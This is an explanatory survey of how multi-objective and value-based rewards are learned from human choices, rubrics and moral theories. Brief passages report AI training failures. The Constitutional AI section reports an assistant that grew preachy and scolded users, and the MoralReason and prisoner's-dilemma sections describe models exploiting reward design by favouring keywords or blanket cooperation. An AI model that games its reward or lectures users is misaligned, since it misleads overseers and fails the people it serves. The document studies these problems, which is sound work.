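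In a second environment, where the agent had to balance deliveries, helping people and cleaning, Peschl and colleagues replaced some answers with random ones. Even 10% random answers made the results clearly worse. But well-chosen questions with 30% random answers still gave slightly better results than randomly chosen questions with no random answers. The study had no human participants.

MORAL's weights are also harder to interpret than those in the 2026 work, because each weight belongs to an expert rather than a named value. In the second environment, both experts avoided breaking vases, so each learned reward mixed that concern with another one. One benefit was that when the researchers gave answers that favoured breaking vases, the agent still broke fewer, because no weighting of the two rewards favoured breaking them.

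How many comparisons does a learner need? According to Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, the number grows in proportion to

d × log(1/δ) / ε²

where d is the number of values, ε is the acceptable error in the weights and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The steps in their printed proof actually lead to ε⁴, which would make it sixteen times, but ε² is the usual rate for logistic regression. Despite the title, their algorithm takes the reward for each value as given and learns only how to weight them.

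Their result requires the compared options to differ in enough independent ways. If fuel and time always changed together, no number of comparisons could separate their weights. If they almost always changed together, the formula would still apply, but with a much larger constant factor.

### People whom no weighted sum describes

All these methods assume that a person gives each value a fixed weight and adds up the weighted scores. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a sum lets a high score on any value make up for a low score on any other, and that it cannot reach some reasonable compromises whatever the weights.

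The firefighting example contains such a compromise. At intensity 3, aggressive suppression is the only action that scores at least 0.5 on both values. A firefighter who insists on that minimum will therefore always choose it, even though no weights make it the best choice. A maximum-entropy learner trained on this firefighter's choices would have to treat them as mistakes. Even its best-fitting weights would give aggressive suppression a probability of only about 26%, lower than the probability of evacuating.

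A weighted sum can imitate a strict priority between two values if the lower-priority value is limited. MORAL's simulated expert put saving people before fighting fires. An agent in that task could earn at most 7.5 points at the extinguisher, so a weighted sum could match the expert's priority by making each rescue worth more than 7.5 points. If the lower-priority value could grow without limit, no finite weight would be enough.

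Shah and colleagues infer absolute limits from behaviour, along with weights for choosing among the options that remain. Their method marks a state as forbidden if nobody visits it and ruling it out makes the observed trips sufficiently more probable. For example, if a shortcut through water would suit everyone and nobody takes it, the water is probably off limits. In a small grid world with two kinds of traveller, one drawn to grass and the other to rocks, the method found about 95% of the forbidden squares on average. About 13% of the squares it marked were allowed squares that travellers had no reason to visit.

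This approach covers forbidden places but not a cap on a trip's total fuel use, unless the state records the fuel used so far. It also doesn't handle limits that people occasionally break, such as a speed limit.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, question whether a person always has a hidden exchange rate. They let people answer that two trips are incomparable, as well as that one is better or that both are equally good. Their model makes this answer more likely when the values disagree strongly. For two trips whose scores differ by δ₁ and δ₂, the four possible answers get these strengths:

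first better = (δ₁ + δ₂)/2

second better = −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2

equally good = α

incomparable = γ × |δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its strength. The constants α, β and γ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers. The city route is 0.3 better than the highway on efficiency and 0.8 worse on sustainability. With α = 0.1, β = 0 and γ = 2, the person calls the routes incomparable 60% of the time, prefers the highway 16% of the time and the city 10%. A method that accepts only preferences would discard most of these answers or force the person to choose.

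Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more values, no model that handles incomparability sensibly can have a convex loss, so training may settle on a poor solution. Such a model also yields a set of reasonable policies with no single best one, so someone still has to choose among them.

### Weights that change with the situation

A person may also have different weights in different situations. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) compared people's answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values with the priorities they gave in concrete situations. The questionnaire captured broad differences between people but only weakly predicted the order of their priorities in a given situation. The topic made a large difference. Conformity had a larger average share than self-direction on law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but a smaller one on personal life choices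 (0.115 against 0.361).

Suppose a driver gives efficiency three times the weight of sustainability on business trips and takes the city route, but weights them equally on leisure trips and takes the highway. No single set of weights predicts both choices. A maximum-entropy learner would treat the switching as noise and fit weights that make the two routes about equally attractive.

Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose to make the weights a function of context:

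score(c, e) = w₁(c) × A₁(e) + w₂(c) × A₂(e) + …

Here c is the context (such as business or leisure), e is the option, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the option's scores on each value. Each value means the same thing for everyone, but each person has a second model that computes their weights from features of the context. Within a single context, the weights are as easy to read as before. A neural network that combined the values nonlinearly could represent more kinds of people, but the priorities it learned would be much harder to read.

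If weights can vary by context and every trip counts as its own context, some set of weights would fit almost any choice, so the weights would predict nothing. The researchers note that the weights might even differ between 9:00 and 9:01. They suggest limiting the number of contexts, for instance by grouping similar ones or using explicit rules. Having fewer contexts also leaves more data for estimating the weights in each one.

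They have not yet tested the proposal, and their 2026 article still lists context as future work. In the earlier *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues learned context-dependent route preferences, though without named values, from more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites psychology research suggesting that people trade off the same considerations differently depending on the format of the question. A driver's answers about hypothetical routes might therefore imply different weights than their actual trips do. A system that combines stated preferences with observed behaviour, as MORAL does, would then need a rule for which to trust.

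## What happens when people differ in their values?

An observer who sees only people's choices can easily mistake a disagreement about what a value means for one about how much it matters. Suppose a direct train runs once an hour and costs 22 francs. Another connection takes just as long and requires one change, but it runs every 15 minutes and costs 20 francs. A traveller takes the frequent connection because comfort, to her, means not having to plan around a timetable. A learner that measures comfort only by the number of changes will infer that she gave up comfort to save 2 francs, and will raise its estimate of how much weight she gives to cost. If the price of the frequent connection later rose to 24 francs, the learner would predict that she would switch to the direct train, but she wouldn't. Asking her which option is more comfortable would have revealed the mistake.

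### One set of meanings, several sets of weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) assume that people in a society agree on what values mean but weight them differently. Their model has one grounding for everyone, a small number of groups with their own value weights, and a rule that assigns each person to a group. The description would be simplest with a single group and most faithful with one group per person.

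Three measures show how good a description is. All of them use the *discordance* d, which is the share of comparisons that two rankings order differently:

coherence of value v = 1 − average over people of d(shared scores on v, the person's judgements on v)

representativeness = 1 − average over people of d(totals under the group's weights, the person's own choices)

conciseness = the smallest d between the totals of any two groups

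If a traveller makes nine choices and her group's weights predict eight of them, her discordance is 1/9. Representativeness is the share of choices that the model gets right, averaged over everyone. The coherence of a whole grounding is the average coherence of its values. Conciseness measures how different the two most similar groups are. If it is 0, those two groups order every pair the same way, so one of them is unnecessary.

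More groups usually raise representativeness and lower conciseness. To balance the two, the researchers maximise a version of the Dunn index, a standard measure of how well a set of clusters fits:

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

The method allows only groundings with the highest coherence it can reach, so it cannot change the meaning of a value to predict choices better.

### How the algorithm finds the groups

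The algorithm has to find the groups, the weights and the value scores together. It adapts MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method for language models, and repeats three steps:

1. Assign each person to the group whose weights predict that person's choices best.
2. Adjust the value scores and the weights by gradient descent, to reduce the errors on people's choices and on their judgements about single values, and to push the predictions of the two most similar groups apart.
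3. For each value, check the coherence. If it has fallen below the best level so far, increase the penalty for errors on that value. If it has stayed at that level, relax the penalty slightly.

The third step prioritises the meanings by increasing the penalty until the scores are consistent with them again. The published formula subtracts the penalty, but the method needs to add it, so minimising the formula as printed would reward wrong meanings.

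Alternating in this way can get stuck on a poor grouping. The researchers therefore keep several candidate solutions, pick a good one, sometimes add or remove a group and randomly change its numbers, and train it further.

The study's supplement uses three train routes to give a counterexample to the seemingly simpler approach of learning the meanings first and the weights afterwards. Route A is the fastest and most expensive, B is the slowest and cheapest, and C is between them in both speed and price. A traveller prefers A to B and B to C.

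| Route | Time score | Cost score | Total with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total if C's cost score is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Both versions of C's cost score rank the routes correctly on cost. With a score of 0.3, the weights reproduce the traveller's preferences. With 0.7, no weights can, because A beats B only if time has the larger weight, and B beats C only if cost does. Judgements that give only an order don't determine the sizes of the scores. Learning everything together uses people's choices to determine them, but a value's scores then depend partly on what people chose, and not only on what they mean by the word.

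### Three groups of train travellers

The researchers tried the method on the Swiss train data, which contain nine choices from each of 388 people, or 3,492 in all. The data come from a survey about hypothetical trips, and Apollo, a software package for modelling choices, includes them as an example.

The model predicted 80.7% of choices with a single set of weights for everyone and 84.5% with three groups. The table gives averages over ten runs.

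| Group | Travellers | Weights for time, cost, comfort | Choices predicted | Business trips | Shopping trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

Conciseness was 0.429, so even the two most similar groups disagreed on about 43% of the pairs. The Dunn index was therefore 0.429/0.155, or about 2.8.

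The researchers chose the number of groups themselves. They let the algorithm use up to 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 12 groups, and it always used the maximum. The Dunn index was highest with two groups, but the researchers chose three because two predicted only 81.5% of choices, hardly better than one.

The last two columns are the best evidence that the groups reflect real differences between people, because the algorithm had no data on why people were travelling. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group. Incomes were also about 10% above average in the time group and about 9% below average in the cost group.

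The link between the time group and business travel is stronger than the link between the cost group and shopping. The time group contained about 20 business travellers, compared with 8 if they were spread evenly, which is very unlikely to be chance. The cost group contained about 6 shoppers, compared with 3 if they were spread evenly, and a random group of 38 people would include that many roughly one time in twelve. The researchers report that the pattern was consistent across runs, but all the runs used the same 388 people.

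### Whose idea of comfort?

Coherence was a perfect 1 in every run, which means that the networks recovered Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' definitions of the values. It could not have revealed a disagreement between travellers about what the values meant, because nobody had asked them. The data dictionary from Apollo lists each person's choices, the features of the routes and some background on the traveller, but no judgements about single values. The researchers derived these judgements from their own rules, which were the same for every traveller. For example, to count as more comfortable, a route needed both fewer changes and a shorter headway, the interval between trains.

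The definition of comfort also had a gap. In 28% of the pairs, neither route was better on both changes and headway, and the researchers let the model score comfort freely there. When the model had only one group, it put 99% of the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that it exploited this freedom. The comfort network received all four features, including time and price, so in these pairs the model could score the cheaper or faster route as more comfortable whenever that helped to predict a choice.

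The gap can't account for the whole result. Even if the model got every undefined case right, it would still have to predict about 73% of the remaining choices, where the comfort rule fixed the answer, to reach 80.7% overall. Fewer changes and more frequent trains clearly mattered to people, but so did time and price. Apollo's *LC with covariates output* (2025) fits a standard statistical model with two classes of traveller to the same data. All four features have a clear effect in both classes, so neither class resembles people who care about comfort alone. The estimates imply that travellers in one class would pay about 16 francs to save an hour and 3.40 francs to avoid a change, and those in the other about 45 francs and 12 francs.

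The name "comfort group" may therefore reflect the model more than the group's 262 members. Giving the comfort network only changes and headway as inputs would be a simple check, but asking travellers about the undefined cases would be a better one.

### How much does grouping improve predictions?

The supplement reports results for several variants of the method, which show how much accuracy is lost by using named values. Guessing would achieve a 50% match on the value rules.

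| Variant | Choices predicted | Value rules matched |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, no named values | 96.4% | About 50% or less |
| One group, weak priority for meanings | 89.5% | Time 64%, cost 90%, comfort 95% |
| Three groups, weak priority for meanings | 86.4% | Time 92%, cost 79%, comfort 90% |
| Three groups, full method | 84.5% | 100% |
| One group, full method | 80.7% | 100% |
| One group, meanings learned first and then frozen | 75.0% | 100% |

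Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from the top row that people's choices are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. But the networks may instead have memorised the choices. Networks of the size they used have about 2,700 adjustable numbers, and they were fitted to 3,492 yes-or-no choices. No two travellers compared the same routes, so a single flexible function could fit people with conflicting priorities by treating each pair of routes as a special case. The researchers describe no separate test set, so we can't tell from the figures which explanation is right.

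The same doubt applies to the improvement from 80.7% to 84.5%, which is about one extra correct choice for every three travellers. The algorithm places each person in whichever group fits best, so some improvement is almost guaranteed, even if people's differences are mostly noise.

Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Flexibility without foresight*, examined this problem with data on 400 people's daily travel and 2,147 people's choices between vaccines. Models that allowed for different kinds of people fitted the data better but did not forecast new people's choices any better, because nobody knows which group a new person belongs to and the forecast has to average over all the groups. The models did forecast better for people whose earlier choices were already in the data. The Swiss groups might therefore help a travel app that knows a customer's history, but probably not a railway trying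 to predict the choices of people whose history it doesn't know.

### Asking people while the agent learns

The train study dealt with single choices. In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to sequences of actions, using simulated people in the firefighting and driving tasks. The 15 firefighters had five different sets of weights among them, and the 28 drivers had 14.

In such tasks, a fixed set of comparisons may not cover the behaviour that an agent discovers later. The extended method starts with a fixed set and collects more comparisons while the agent learns. At regular intervals, some of the people compare pairs of recent trajectories and say which one serves each value better and which one they prefer overall. The algorithm then revises the scores, weights and groups, and the agent continues learning with the new rewards.

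The researchers held back half of the original comparisons for testing. They compared the method with the earlier one, which collects no new answers, and with PbMORL, an existing algorithm that collects answers during learning but doesn't identify groups.

| Task | Method | Choices predicted | Coherence of the worst-learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | No new questions | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| Fires | PbMORL | 92.2% | 86.3% |
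| Fires | New method | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| Driving | No new questions | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| Driving | PbMORL | 89.0% | 64.9% |
| Driving | New method | 90.8% | 74.8% |

These tests are better than the train study's because the comparisons were not in the learner's training data. But they came from people who were, and Hess and van Cranenburgh also found that grouping helps in that case. The method found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six groups of drivers, who had 14 sets of weights. Comfort was the hardest value to learn in the driving task.

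Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list settings for the fires in which each of 11 firefighters compared 300 pairs every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That is 120,000 comparisons per firefighter and about 1.3 million in total, each with a judgement on both values and an overall preference. They note that PbMORL demands more of people, because it asks for preferences under weights that are not their own, and they accept that real use would require fewer questions.

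All the simulated people also judged the values by the same scores, so the extension tests whether the method can learn a shared meaning, but not whether real people share one.

### When people mean different things

If people supplied their own judgements, the coherence measure could show that a society has no shared grounding, but because it is an average, it can hide a minority's disagreement. Suppose that when changes and headway conflict, 90% of travellers judge comfort by changes and 10% by headway. If the two conflict in 28% of pairs, a score that follows the majority agrees with the minority on the other 72%. Coherence is then 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 72% = 97.2%, which looks like near-consensus even though the score is wrong for the minority in every pair where the two groups disagree.

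The algorithm would then fit weights to the minority's choices, as in the example of the frequent train. It might put these travellers in the cost group, and an assistant acting for them would look for cheap tickets. Reporting coherence for each person, or at least for the worst-served group, would show the problem. The 2026 questions would already allow this, since each person answers them for every value.

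One alternative is to learn a separate reward for each person. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a reward model to each user's feedback and aims to give each user their own policy. No one's meaning then has to match anyone else's, but each model has only one person's data to learn from. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) rejects separate models because a few noisy labels per user make the estimates very unstable. It first trains a shared network to represent situations and actions, using everyone's trajectories but no preferences. It then freezes that network and fits a small reward model for each group of users. Separate models for the Swiss travellers would have the same difficulty, since each traveller made only nine choices.

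Ignoring these differences also causes problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of two users, one who prefers a formal answer and one who prefers a casual answer. A single reward model trained on both users' preferences scores the two answers about the same and satisfies neither user.

Some recent work on language models keeps the idea of shared scores and personal weights but gives up the names. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) starts from a method called LoRe, which learns a set of reward directions common to all users and a weight for each direction and user:

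reward for user u = w₁(u) × direction₁ + w₂(u) × direction₂ + …

This has the same form as a grounding with value weights, except that the directions come from people's overall preferences and nobody has said what they stand for. Many different sets of directions also give the same predictions. A user with weights of 2 and 1 on directions A and B gets the same rewards from weights of 1 and 1 on the directions A + B and A. If A were safety and B comfort, the second description would treat a mixture of the two as a single value. Questions about one named value at a time rule out such mixtures, so they are worth asking even when people differ in what they mean by a value.

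Learning common directions also requires users whose weights differ enough. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when personal preferences reveal all the directions needed to serve individuals. If every user weighted safety and comfort equally, for instance, a learner could infer only the sum of the two scores from their choices, and would be unprepared for a user who cared about safety alone.

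A learner could give each group its own grounding as well as its own weights, which is a compromise between one grounding for everyone and one for each person. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list groundings that depend on the person as future work. Such a model would need many more judgements about single values, and a weight of 0.7 on comfort would no longer mean the same thing in two groups. The PRISM dataset could help show whether this extra complexity is necessary. According to Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, it records how people rated language-model answers on qualities such as safety and helpfulness, and how important each quality was to them. It therefore separates disagreement about how well an answer meets a quality from disagreement about how much that quality matters. However, all its content is in English and its participants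 were online workers.

### One decision for everyone

Separate rewards or weights for each person are enough when each person can have a different result, such as a personal route, but not when everyone has to share one, such as a timetable or a traffic light.

Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, let simulated drivers vote on the goal of a traffic light. They trained one network to minimise stops and another to minimise waiting. When used alone, the network that minimised stops never changed the light, so cars on one road waited forever, while the network that minimised waiting switched the light constantly. In the combined system, approaching drivers voted every five seconds, and their votes set the weight of each network's recommendation. With drivers evenly split between the two aims, this kept both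 stops and waiting reasonably low, though each network alone did better on its own aim. Weighting by the share of votes mostly worked better than letting the majority decide. Drivers state their priorities, so nobody has to infer them, but drivers can choose only between aims that the designers have already defined.

Vamplew and colleagues describe ways to combine people's scores that protect those who do worst. Suppose one timetable gives two passengers scores of 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. The first has the higher sum, but the second ranks higher under two of these methods. The generalised Gini function puts more weight on the lower score, and with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 it gives 3.7 to the first timetable and 4.3 to the second. Nash social welfare, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, gives 3.0 and 4.5.

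The Nash method has an advantage for learned rewards because their scale can differ arbitrarily from person to person, and the method's ranking doesn't depend on that scale. Doubling all of one passenger's scores doubles both timetables' products, so their order stays the same. But the method requires non-negative scores, and the scores in the Swiss study were all negative. Someone would first have to decide what counts as zero for each passenger, and that decision can change which timetable ranks first.

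## How are written principles turned into rewards for language models?

When the agent is a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the whole reply. Liu and colleagues explain that many training methods treat each prompt as a separate problem, so each reply gets a single reward instead of a sum of rewards over several steps. A typical reward model scores the reply with a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a language model computes internally from the prompt and reply. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has 4,096 of these features, and they are hard to work with because none has a plain meaning such as fuel consumption.

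Because no column of data measures safety, a designer can instead describe a safe reply in ordinary words and have a language model judge how well each reply fits the description. The description can be a set of general principles, a checklist for one question or a list of named attributes.

### General principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at the company Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels about harm. They started from a model trained only to be helpful, and wrote 16 principles. One of them asks for the reply "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The method has five steps:

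1. The helpful model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. It then criticises its answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, four times in all.
2. The researchers train a language model on the rewritten answers.
3. This new model writes two replies to each harmful prompt. Another model, the judge, receives both replies and one randomly chosen principle, and picks the better reply.
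4. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these judgements about harm and 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness, in the same way as from any other comparisons.
5. The new model trains by reinforcement learning to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

The judge's probabilities for its answers can be used directly as graded labels. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 0.48 and "B" 0.12. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2, and a reward model that fits the label exactly scores reply A higher than reply B by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Bai and colleagues found that such labels worked much better than zeros and ones. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, however, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results. Like label smoothing, this limits the gap between the two replies' scores,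 here to at most 0.41.

In this method, a concern counts for more if more of the principles mention it. There is no explicit weight for politeness relative to avoiding harm. Suppose the first reply in a certain kind of pair gets a label of 0.9 under principles about harm and 0.3 under principles about politeness. If half the principles are of each kind, the average label is 0.6 and the first reply is preferred. If three quarters are about politeness, the average is 0.45 and the second reply is preferred. Bai and colleagues note that many of their 16 principles are similar and concern harm in general, so in effect they gave general harm a large weight.

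Crowdworkers then compared the finished models in conversation and found the new assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the test favoured the new assistant, because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer a reply that explained its objections over one that merely refused, if both were equally harmless. The people whose labels trained the other model had no such instruction and had often rewarded plain refusals. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better description of what the researchers wanted rather than from replacing people with a model.

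Training for too long made the assistant preachy. It scolded users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for" regardless of what they had asked. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

### A checklist for each question

A judge given only general principles has to work out what matters for a particular question. A *rubric* spells this out as a list of items that a reply either meets or does not. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Shan and Shao treat principles and rubrics as the same kind of object, with principles fixed before anyone sees the question and rubrics adapted to it. They report that the makers of large models such as DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 now use rubric-like criteria in training.

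Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, mostly from reference answers. A judge model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the reply meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets item j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the item's weight.

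One of the questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit of amount) for full correction. The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast is risky. Suppose a careful reply recommends 150 mEq and warns about the risk but shows no working, while a detailed reply sets out the calculation clearly and recommends all 780 mEq.

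The table shows both replies' scores on five of the rubric's seven items. *RubricArmor*, discussed below, weights all items equally. The "example" weights are printed with this rubric, and Gunjal and colleagues used the "training" weights for their weighted sum.

| Item | Careful reply | Detailed reply | Equal | Example | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Yes | No | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
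| Shows the calculation | No | Yes | 1 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data | No | Yes | 1 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | No | Yes | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Avoids the overcorrection mistake | Yes | No | 1 | −1 for the mistake | 0.9 |
| **Careful reply's reward** | | | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| **Detailed reply's reward** | | | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The dangerous reply wins under two of the three sets of weights. It would also win under the training weights, by 0.51 to 0.49, if the other two items were put back and each reply met one of them. The dangerous reply would get credit for applying the formula (1.0), and the careful reply for explaining why the first dose is only partial (0.7). The choice of items can therefore matter as much as their weights. Because the score is a weighted sum, points for other items can make up for the wrong dose.

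The range of each score affects the result, just as the unit of time did for the two routes. If the judge scored the calculation from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, with the training weights unchanged, a full score would add 1.4 instead of 0.7. The detailed reply would then have 2.4 points and the careful reply 1.9. A negative weight also changes the range of the whole reward. Positive weights keep every reward between 0 and 1, but under the example weights a perfect reply scores 13/12 and the worst possible one −1/12.

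Gunjal and colleagues say that they phrase such "pitfall" items positively, so that a reply gains points by avoiding the mistake. But the item in the printed bicarbonate rubric describes a reply that "does not mention the risks" and has a weight of +0.9, so a judge that read it literally would reward the omission. The pitfall item in their printed science example describes avoiding a mistake but has a weight of −1, so it would penalise a good reply. This is the same kind of slip as the sign error in the firefighting formula. An attentive judge might guess what the item means, but the reward would then depend on that guess.

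### What training on rubrics achieves

The researchers also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, letting the judge decide how to weight the criteria. This worked best overall. In the main experiment, they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on these ratings and compared it with one trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. The model trained with the rubric scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with doctors' rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

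A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. It tested each model on 1,000 HealthBench conversations:

| Source of the training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

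Using either the reference answer or the rubric alone adds about 8 percentage points, and using both adds 12. None of these models was trained with a reward model learned from people's preferences, so the experiment does not show that rubrics beat ordinary preference training. HealthBench also somewhat favours models trained with rubrics, because it scores replies by rubric and GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the test. The gain was much smaller on the multiple-choice questions, which don't have this problem.

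In another comparison, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall items left it at 37.2%. Using only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. So the range of items seems to matter more than their labels, at least when the judge can infer importance without labels, such as that a dose matters more than an explanation. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfall items had no effect because anticipating mistakes is difficult for models. Inconsistent phrasing could be another reason.

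Later studies report modest gains. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-checked items each. Training raised the average share of items met on the validation prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. Replies also became a third shorter, so the model did not meet more items simply by writing more. However, the researchers used the same validation prompts to choose the best version of the model, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new prompts.

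*RubricArmor* (2026) is a method for generating better rubrics, and its reward is simply the fraction of items met. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to adding up points at all, because very different replies can get the same total. They borrow a model from educational testing. In its standard form, a reply of quality q passes item j with probability

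P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(q − bⱼ)))

where bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the item separates good replies from bad ones. The method works backwards from the passes and failures to an estimate of q. On four test sets, a small model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher than with the standard algorithm, GRPO.

The formula still involves addition. If the judge checks the same items for every reply, the reply with the larger sum of aⱼ over the items it passes gets the higher estimate. Each weight aⱼ now depends on how informative the item is, rather than on how much anyone thinks it should count. A safety item that is a weak indicator of the general quality of replies would get a small weight, even if breaking it could kill someone. Yazdani and colleagues assume that all the items measure one shared quality. That may suit a set of facts that a good answer should contain,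 but it would poorly suit values that conflict, like professionalism and proximity.

### A score for each named attribute

A third approach scores each quality separately and then combines the scores, as the road and firefighting models do. Vamplew and colleagues describe several examples from the early 2020s. Zeqiu Wu and others trained separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, and combined them linearly. Haoxiang Wang and others used 19 attributes, including honesty, verbosity and safety, with weights that depend on the context.

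In a model of this second kind, one part of the network learns to predict ratings on each attribute. Another part then learns how much each attribute should count for a given prompt, using comparisons of whole replies. The formula is the same as for a traveller whose weights change between business and leisure trips, except that the context is the prompt instead of the type of trip.

Suppose the careful reply scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, and the detailed reply scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety. If the network treats the question as a medical emergency and gives safety a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3, the careful reply gets the higher total, 0.78 to 0.52. If it treats the question as chemistry homework and gives safety a weight of 0.2 and helpfulness 0.8, the detailed reply gets the higher total, 0.72 to 0.58. A person can read the weights for any one prompt,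 but the rule that produced them is hard to read because it is inside a neural network.

A reward can also be named after a value without measuring how strongly a reply expresses it. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) trained a separate copy of a language model for each of five values from moral foundations theory. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply conformed to the value. Like a share of votes, this probability measures certainty rather than degree, so a mildly kind reply and an extraordinarily kind one could both score 0.99.

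Vamplew and colleagues point out that datasets do not define their attributes consistently, so combining datasets to cover more attributes again raises the question of whether an attribute means the same thing in each. Instead of weighting the scores, developers can train a separate copy of the model for each attribute and then average the copies' parameters in the desired proportions. The user can then change the balance without new training, but the scores used to train each copy still need to be defined.

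### Moral theories as rewards

Some researchers write a moral theory directly into the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points:

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's points | Utilitarian reward |
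|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 2 |

The deontological reward, which represents an ethics of duty, enforces one norm. The agent loses 3 points if it defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise gets 0. A program can compute both rewards from the moves and the points, so neither requires a judge.

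The agent was a version of the small language model Gemma2-2B, and it played against an opponent that copied the agent's last move. When rewarded for its own points, the agent learned to defect. With the deontological reward, it almost never broke the norm, and with the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate. It learned both moral behaviors even though it was prompted to score as many points as possible.

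The researchers then tested the trained agents on four other games. The deontological agent still hardly ever broke its norm. The utilitarian agent cooperated almost regardless of the game, even where defecting would have earned the two players more in total. The likely reason is that cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, the training game, raises the joint total by 2 whatever the opponent does (see the table). So although the reward function stated the utilitarian theory correctly, an agent could get the full reward in training by always cooperating, without considering totals.

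The choice of game also affects whether training carries over to other settings. *Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports that training with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings by up to 35%. The reduction occurred with repeated public goods games, in which players contribute to a common pot, but not with two-player games of reciprocity like the prisoner's dilemma. The game's complexity also had to match the model's ability.

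*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) trained a language model on written moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. For each dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-based point of view, and chose an action for each theory. The model in training got +3 for choosing the action assigned to its theory, −1 for another action and −3 for an unclear answer. It could also earn up to 2 points for using the theory's keywords.

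An and Du set this cap so that keywords could never make up for the wrong action. A wrong action with every keyword earns 1, while a right action with none earns 3. But GRPO compares answers within a group, here of four. If all four choose the wrong action, their rewards differ only by keywords, so training favors answers that use the theory's vocabulary while choosing an action the theory rejects.

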